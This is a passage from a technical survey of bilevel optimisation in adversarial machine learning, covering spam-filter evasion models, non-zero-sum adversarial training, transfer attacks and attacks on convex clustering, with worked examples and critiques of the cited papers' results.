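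In the 2011 model, the attacker incurs a quadratic penalty for changing data, as in the spam example. If the loss is convex and there are no limits on the transformed data, the attacker has only one best reply. The pessimistic assumption that the follower breaks ties against the leader then has no effect, and the KKT conditions can replace the attacker's problem. The model first makes word data continuous with a feature map such as principal component analysis, which represents them by combinations of the original features.

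Benfield and colleagues keep the original words and drop the assumption of a single best reply. They represent each message by 1,000 zeros and ones, which record whether it contains each of the 1,000 most common words. Their attacker generates new messages by choosing two numbers for each word, a cut-off β and a steepness α. For each word in each message, the model draws a random number z between 0 and 1 in advance and sets the word's value to

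(tanh(α(z − β)) + 1)/2.

If α is large, this is close to 1 when z is above β and close to 0 otherwise. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore puts the word in about a tenth of the messages. Let θ stand for all the attacker's numbers. The learner minimises its loss F on the training data and the generated messages, with their true labels. The attacker minimises a separate loss f on the generated messages, with the labels reversed. The program is:

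minimise over w the maximum of F(w, θ) over θ in S(w),

where S(w) contains the attacker's best replies, the values of θ that minimise f(w, θ).

Benfield and colleagues prove that more than one choice of parameters can be the attacker's best reply. If the attacker generates one message, replacing α with −α and β with 2z − β leaves every word's value unchanged, so both choices produce the same message and the same F. The proof doesn't show that the pessimistic assumption changes the learner's result.

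To solve the program, they look for a point where the gradients of F with respect to w and of f with respect to θ are both zero, and where a further condition links the gradients of F and f with respect to θ. With 1,000 words, this gives 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns. They use the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which iteratively reduces the sum of the equations' squared errors. The attacker's problem need not be convex, but the equations are only necessary conditions for an optimum, so a solution may not contain the best classifier or even the attacker's best reply.

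The model also doesn't penalise or limit the attacker's changes. The attacker can best evade the filter by including every word it associates with legitimate mail and none that it associates with spam. The tanh formula never quite reaches 0 or 1, so unless all the filter's weights are zero, the attacker can always improve slightly and, strictly speaking, has no best reply.

The solver avoids such extreme messages largely because of where it starts. Benfield and colleagues begin with α = 1,000, which makes the generator so steep that changing β has almost no effect unless some z lies within about 0.01 of it. The gradients with respect to θ are therefore close to zero at most starting points, and the solver can satisfy the equations without changing the messages much. They found that the results were highly sensitive to the initial β, and most consistent when they chose it to imitate a sample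 of real messages. (The printed formula uses the share of messages that contain each word, but the generator as defined needs the share that do not.) The starting point probably provides much of the restraint on the messages that the quadratic cost provided in the 2011 model.

They evaluated the classifier on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. For each dataset, they trained on the earliest 2,000 examples and tested on each later year separately. They measured performance with P₄, a score that treats both classes alike. If 90 per cent of messages are spam, a filter that labels everything spam has an F1 of 0.95 but a P₄ of zero.

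On email, the new classifier was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 and better in later years. On reviews, it was worse or equal in 2004 and 2005 and consistently better afterwards. One would expect this pattern if the generated data resemble future attacks more than current ones. In the spam example, too, the anticipating learner does slightly worse than the naive one on unaltered messages.

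The comparison with the 2011 model is less clear. Benfield and colleagues varied the number of generated messages from 5 to 25 per cent of the spam or fake reviews in the training set. On email, at least one setting beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003. On reviews, the 2011 model beat every setting from 2004 to 2006. At least one setting matched or beat it in each year from 2007, and all of them beat it from 2012 to 2014. A defender has to choose a setting before seeing future data, so picking the best one in hindsight overstates the practical gain. Settings of 5 or 7.5 per cent usually worked best, which gives the defender some guidance.

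Messages also change for reasons other than evasion, such as new topics and products. A useful control would add the same number of randomly sampled messages, without optimising them. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from the extra data rather than from anticipating an attacker.

### Adversarial training and its two objectives

Adversarial training also lets the learner move first, but usually treats the two sides' goals as exact opposites. For each training example, the attacker finds the permitted change that most increases the loss, and the learner minimises the resulting average loss. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) already described this as a problem with a leader and a follower, and trained a second network to generate the attacker's changes.

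Classification error jumps between right and wrong, so gradient methods cannot use it directly. Researchers replace it with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that this replacement works for the learner but not for the attacker. A suitably scaled smooth loss is an upper bound on the error, so the learner can guarantee a low error by making the loss low, but the attacker cannot guarantee a mistake by making it high.

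For example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two outcomes. In the first, the right class gets a probability of 0.11 and every other class gets at most 0.10, so the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. In the second, the right class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first outcome, in which the attack fails.

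Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. This difference is positive exactly when the model makes a mistake. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the altered examples, so the program is bilevel and no longer zero-sum. The change matters only with three or more classes, because with two classes cross-entropy rises whenever this difference does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument, including the proof that the attacker and learner must optimise different objectives to keep the guarantee on classification error.

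The learner's gradient is also harder to compute when the attacker and learner have different objectives. If the attacker maximises the learner's own loss, a small change in the attacker's reply leaves that loss unchanged to first order, so the learner can treat the altered input as fixed. Otherwise the exact gradient must include the effect of the change in the reply. In the spam example, ignoring this effect leads to a weight of 1.134 instead of 1.093. The training algorithm of Robey and colleagues computes altered images and then differentiates the loss on them, so it appears to omit this effect and may not reach the solution of its own bilevel program.

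They tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), is unrelated to the sensor attack of the same name. PGD, the usual attack, takes repeated gradient steps, and APGD is a stronger version. MART is another form of adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 for the version that did best on held-out data and the version at the end of training.

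| Training attack | Clean, best version | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 48.4% | 41.6% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA training largely avoids the late loss of robustness that affects the other methods. If the learner keeps the best version of the model instead of the last, the methods are much closer in robustness, especially against APGD. BETA also takes more computation than its number of steps suggests, because it runs a separate attack for each of the nine wrong classes.

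BETA was nearly as effective at testing existing models as AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On nine of the most robust models of the time, its estimates of accuracy under attack were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. BETA's main advantage over AutoAttack is therefore its simplicity. A version of APGD that also targets individual classes did as well as BETA or slightly better with the same number of steps, so much of BETA's strength may come from trying each wrong class separately.

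Robey and colleagues use the second level to give the attacker a different goal, but a bilevel form can also be useful when the objectives really are opposites. In *Bilevel Optimization for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrite min-max problems in bilevel form to make them easier to compute. Their examples include generative adversarial networks, where one network produces data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. They report better generated images and, for a related training method, higher accuracy with noisy labels.

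### Attacks that must work on another model

An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can compute the attack on a substitute. For changes to inputs, this transfer attack is usually a one-level optimisation problem. The attacker starts from some initial change and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the substitute's loss. The resulting change may exploit a peculiarity of the substitute and have little effect on other models.

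*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) adds a second level by optimising the initial change to the input. An earlier method, BETAK, also learns this initial change, with guidance from several models. The paper's method, BMAT, adapts the substitute model as well.

At the lower level of BMAT, the attacker alters the input to increase the substitute's loss, while the substitute's parameters are updated to reduce its loss on both the altered and original inputs. The idea is that a change that still works despite these updates is more likely to exploit features that other models share. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the initial change so that the result also fools a second model available to the attacker. Both levels are therefore part of preparing the attack, and neither describes how the target was trained.

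The initial change affects the result only because the attack takes a limited number of steps or may end at different local optima. The printed gradient formula, which relies on implicit differentiation, does not capture this effect. It needs the mixed derivative of the lower-level objective with respect to the initial and final changes, but this derivative is zero because the initial change does not appear in that objective. A usable gradient has to come from differentiating through the attack's steps, as in unrolling.

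For image classification, the substitute was a ResNet-50 and the second model was Inception-v3. Liu and co-authors report a 26.2 per cent gain in attack success on ImageNet, across ten target models and 16 existing attack methods. It is unclear whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. A rise from 50 to 63 per cent, for example, is a relative gain of 26 per cent but a gain of 13 percentage points. For segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, they report that BMAT reduced the mean overlap between predicted and true regions by 46.4 per cent on ADE20K and 43.7 per cent on Cityscapes, two datasets of labelled scenes.

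The choice of targets may favour the method. Four of the ten classification targets come from the same Inception family as the second model, so success against them is weaker evidence that the attack transfers to unfamiliar designs. The other six are a better test, and three of them are transformers, a different kind of network. A fair comparison would also give the existing attacks both models, because otherwise some of the gain could come from having a second model rather than from the bilevel method.

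### Clusters fitted to altered inputs

In clustering, the learner groups similar unlabelled points together. It fits its model to the inputs themselves, so changing an input makes the learner solve its problem again. The attacker is therefore the leader once more, as in poisoning.

*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) examines this for convex clustering. The learner gives each point xᵢ its own centre yᵢ and solves:

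minimise over all the centres: ½ Σᵢ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖, where the second sum runs over all pairs.

The first term keeps each centre near its point, and the second pulls the centres together. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between points i and j, and γ sets the overall strength of the pull. Points with the same centre form a cluster. The problem is strongly convex, so it has one solution.

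Zheng and Li propose two attack models. One maximises a measure U of how much the clusters change, subject to a limit on the size of the perturbation. The other finds the smallest perturbation for which U reaches a chosen level. In both, the clusters must come from solving the learner's problem on the altered data.

They also give conditions under which a perturbation leaves the clusters unchanged. Links between points in the same cluster must be strong enough relative to any differences in those points' links to other clusters. The clusters must have different averages, and γ must lie within a certain range. With two clusters and all wᵢⱼ equal to 1, the lower limit on γ is the greatest distance between two points in a cluster divided by the number of points in that cluster, using whichever cluster gives the larger value. The upper limit is the distance between the two cluster averages divided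 by the total number of points.

The next table applies this to their example of four points on a line, with γ fixed at 2.5. The attacker moves only the third point.

| Positions of points 1 to 4 | Required range of γ | Clusters at γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 10, 14 | 2 to 2.75 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| 0, 2, 17, 14 | 1.5 to 3.63 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| 0, 2, 20, 14 | 3 to 4 | {1, 2}, {3} and {4} |
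| 0, 2, −4, 14 | None | {1, 2, 3} and {4} |

The third row contradicts a corollary in the paper, which implies that the clusters cannot change if the links are strong enough and the range of γ is not empty. Both conditions hold in that row, but the chosen γ is outside the range. For the same reason, Zheng and Li's safe interval for the third point, from 8.8 to 22.7, is too wide if γ stays at 2.5, because the guarantee then covers only positions from 9 to 19.

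They measure the change with a quantity δ, which counts the pairs of points that were in the same cluster and are now in different ones, or the reverse. It counts each pair twice. If there are two clusters and s of the n points move from one to the other, δ = 2s(n − s). With initial clusters of four points and one point, moving one point gives δ = 8, while moving two or three gives δ = 12.

The equal values for two and three moves seem reasonable, although Zheng and Li treat them as a failure of the measure. Cluster names are arbitrary, so one can get the same result as moving three points by keeping the larger cluster and exchanging just two. Zheng and Li instead recommend one minus the Rand index, which is the share of pairs whose relation has changed. This equals δ/(n(n − 1)), so it is the same measure on a different scale, with the same properties.

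In one experiment, Zheng and Li clustered 100 irises by a single feature and shifted the values of five flowers by the same amount. The clusters stayed the same for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster and δ jumped to 1,128. With a budget of 7, the most harmful shift was −6.45, which gave a δ of 4,974 without using the full budget. The feature appears to be petal width, which runs from 0.1 to 2.5 centimetres in the standard data, so unless they rescaled it, the shifts of 4.30 and −6.45 exceed its whole range.

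Since δ is constant between jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient method no direction to follow. On three data sets, a search over a grid of values found more harmful shifts than a general-purpose solver, but took three to six times as long. A grid is practical here because the attacker chooses only one number. It would be impractical if the attacker could move 100 points separately, so a larger attack would need a smoother measure of harm or a search method that does not rely on gradients.

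### When an indirect attack on inputs is possible

The definitions of direct, indirect and hybrid attacks also apply to attacks on inputs if inputs replace tasks. The attacker wants to change the results for the target inputs and can alter the attacking inputs. But if a fixed model processes each input separately, altering one input doesn't change the result for another. An indirect attack is then impossible, and a hybrid attack gains nothing from altering inputs that aren't targets.

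When the learner refits the model, moving one point can change another point's cluster. In the four-point example, an attacker who can move only the fourth point can separate the third from its cluster by moving the fourth from 14 to 16. The third point stays at 10, but its centre separates from the fourth point's and it becomes a cluster of its own. Moving the fourth point further right has no more effect on the others, because the pull between two separate centres on a line depends on their order and not on the distance between them. This limits what an indirect attacker can do with one point, provided the link strengths wᵢⱼ stay fixed. If the learner calculates them from the data, the attacker can change them too, much as an attacker on linked tasks can change Ω.

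The iris experiment shows the same effect in real data. The attacker shifted five flowers but six changed cluster, so at least one changed cluster without being shifted. Because δ covers all 100 flowers, all of them are targets, and the attack was not strictly indirect. It would have been indirect if the attacker had targeted only flowers it did not shift.

Inputs can also affect each other without the model being refitted, as in the attacks on graphs and sensor networks described earlier. This can also happen when a batch of inputs shares a calculation. Suppose a fixed model subtracts the batch average from each value and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. In a batch containing 2 and 0, the average is 1, so the model classifies the 2 as positive. If the attacker changes the 0 to 6, the average rises to 4 and the model classifies the 2 as negative.

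A learner that anticipates attacks creates a weaker link between altered and unaltered messages. In the spam example, it raises w from 1 to 1.093 because it expects some messages to be altered, and this also changes the scores of unaltered messages. But the attacker cannot use this link once training has fixed the model. The attacker would have to change what the learner expects, for example by altering the messages from which it estimates the cost of evasion, which would again be poisoning.
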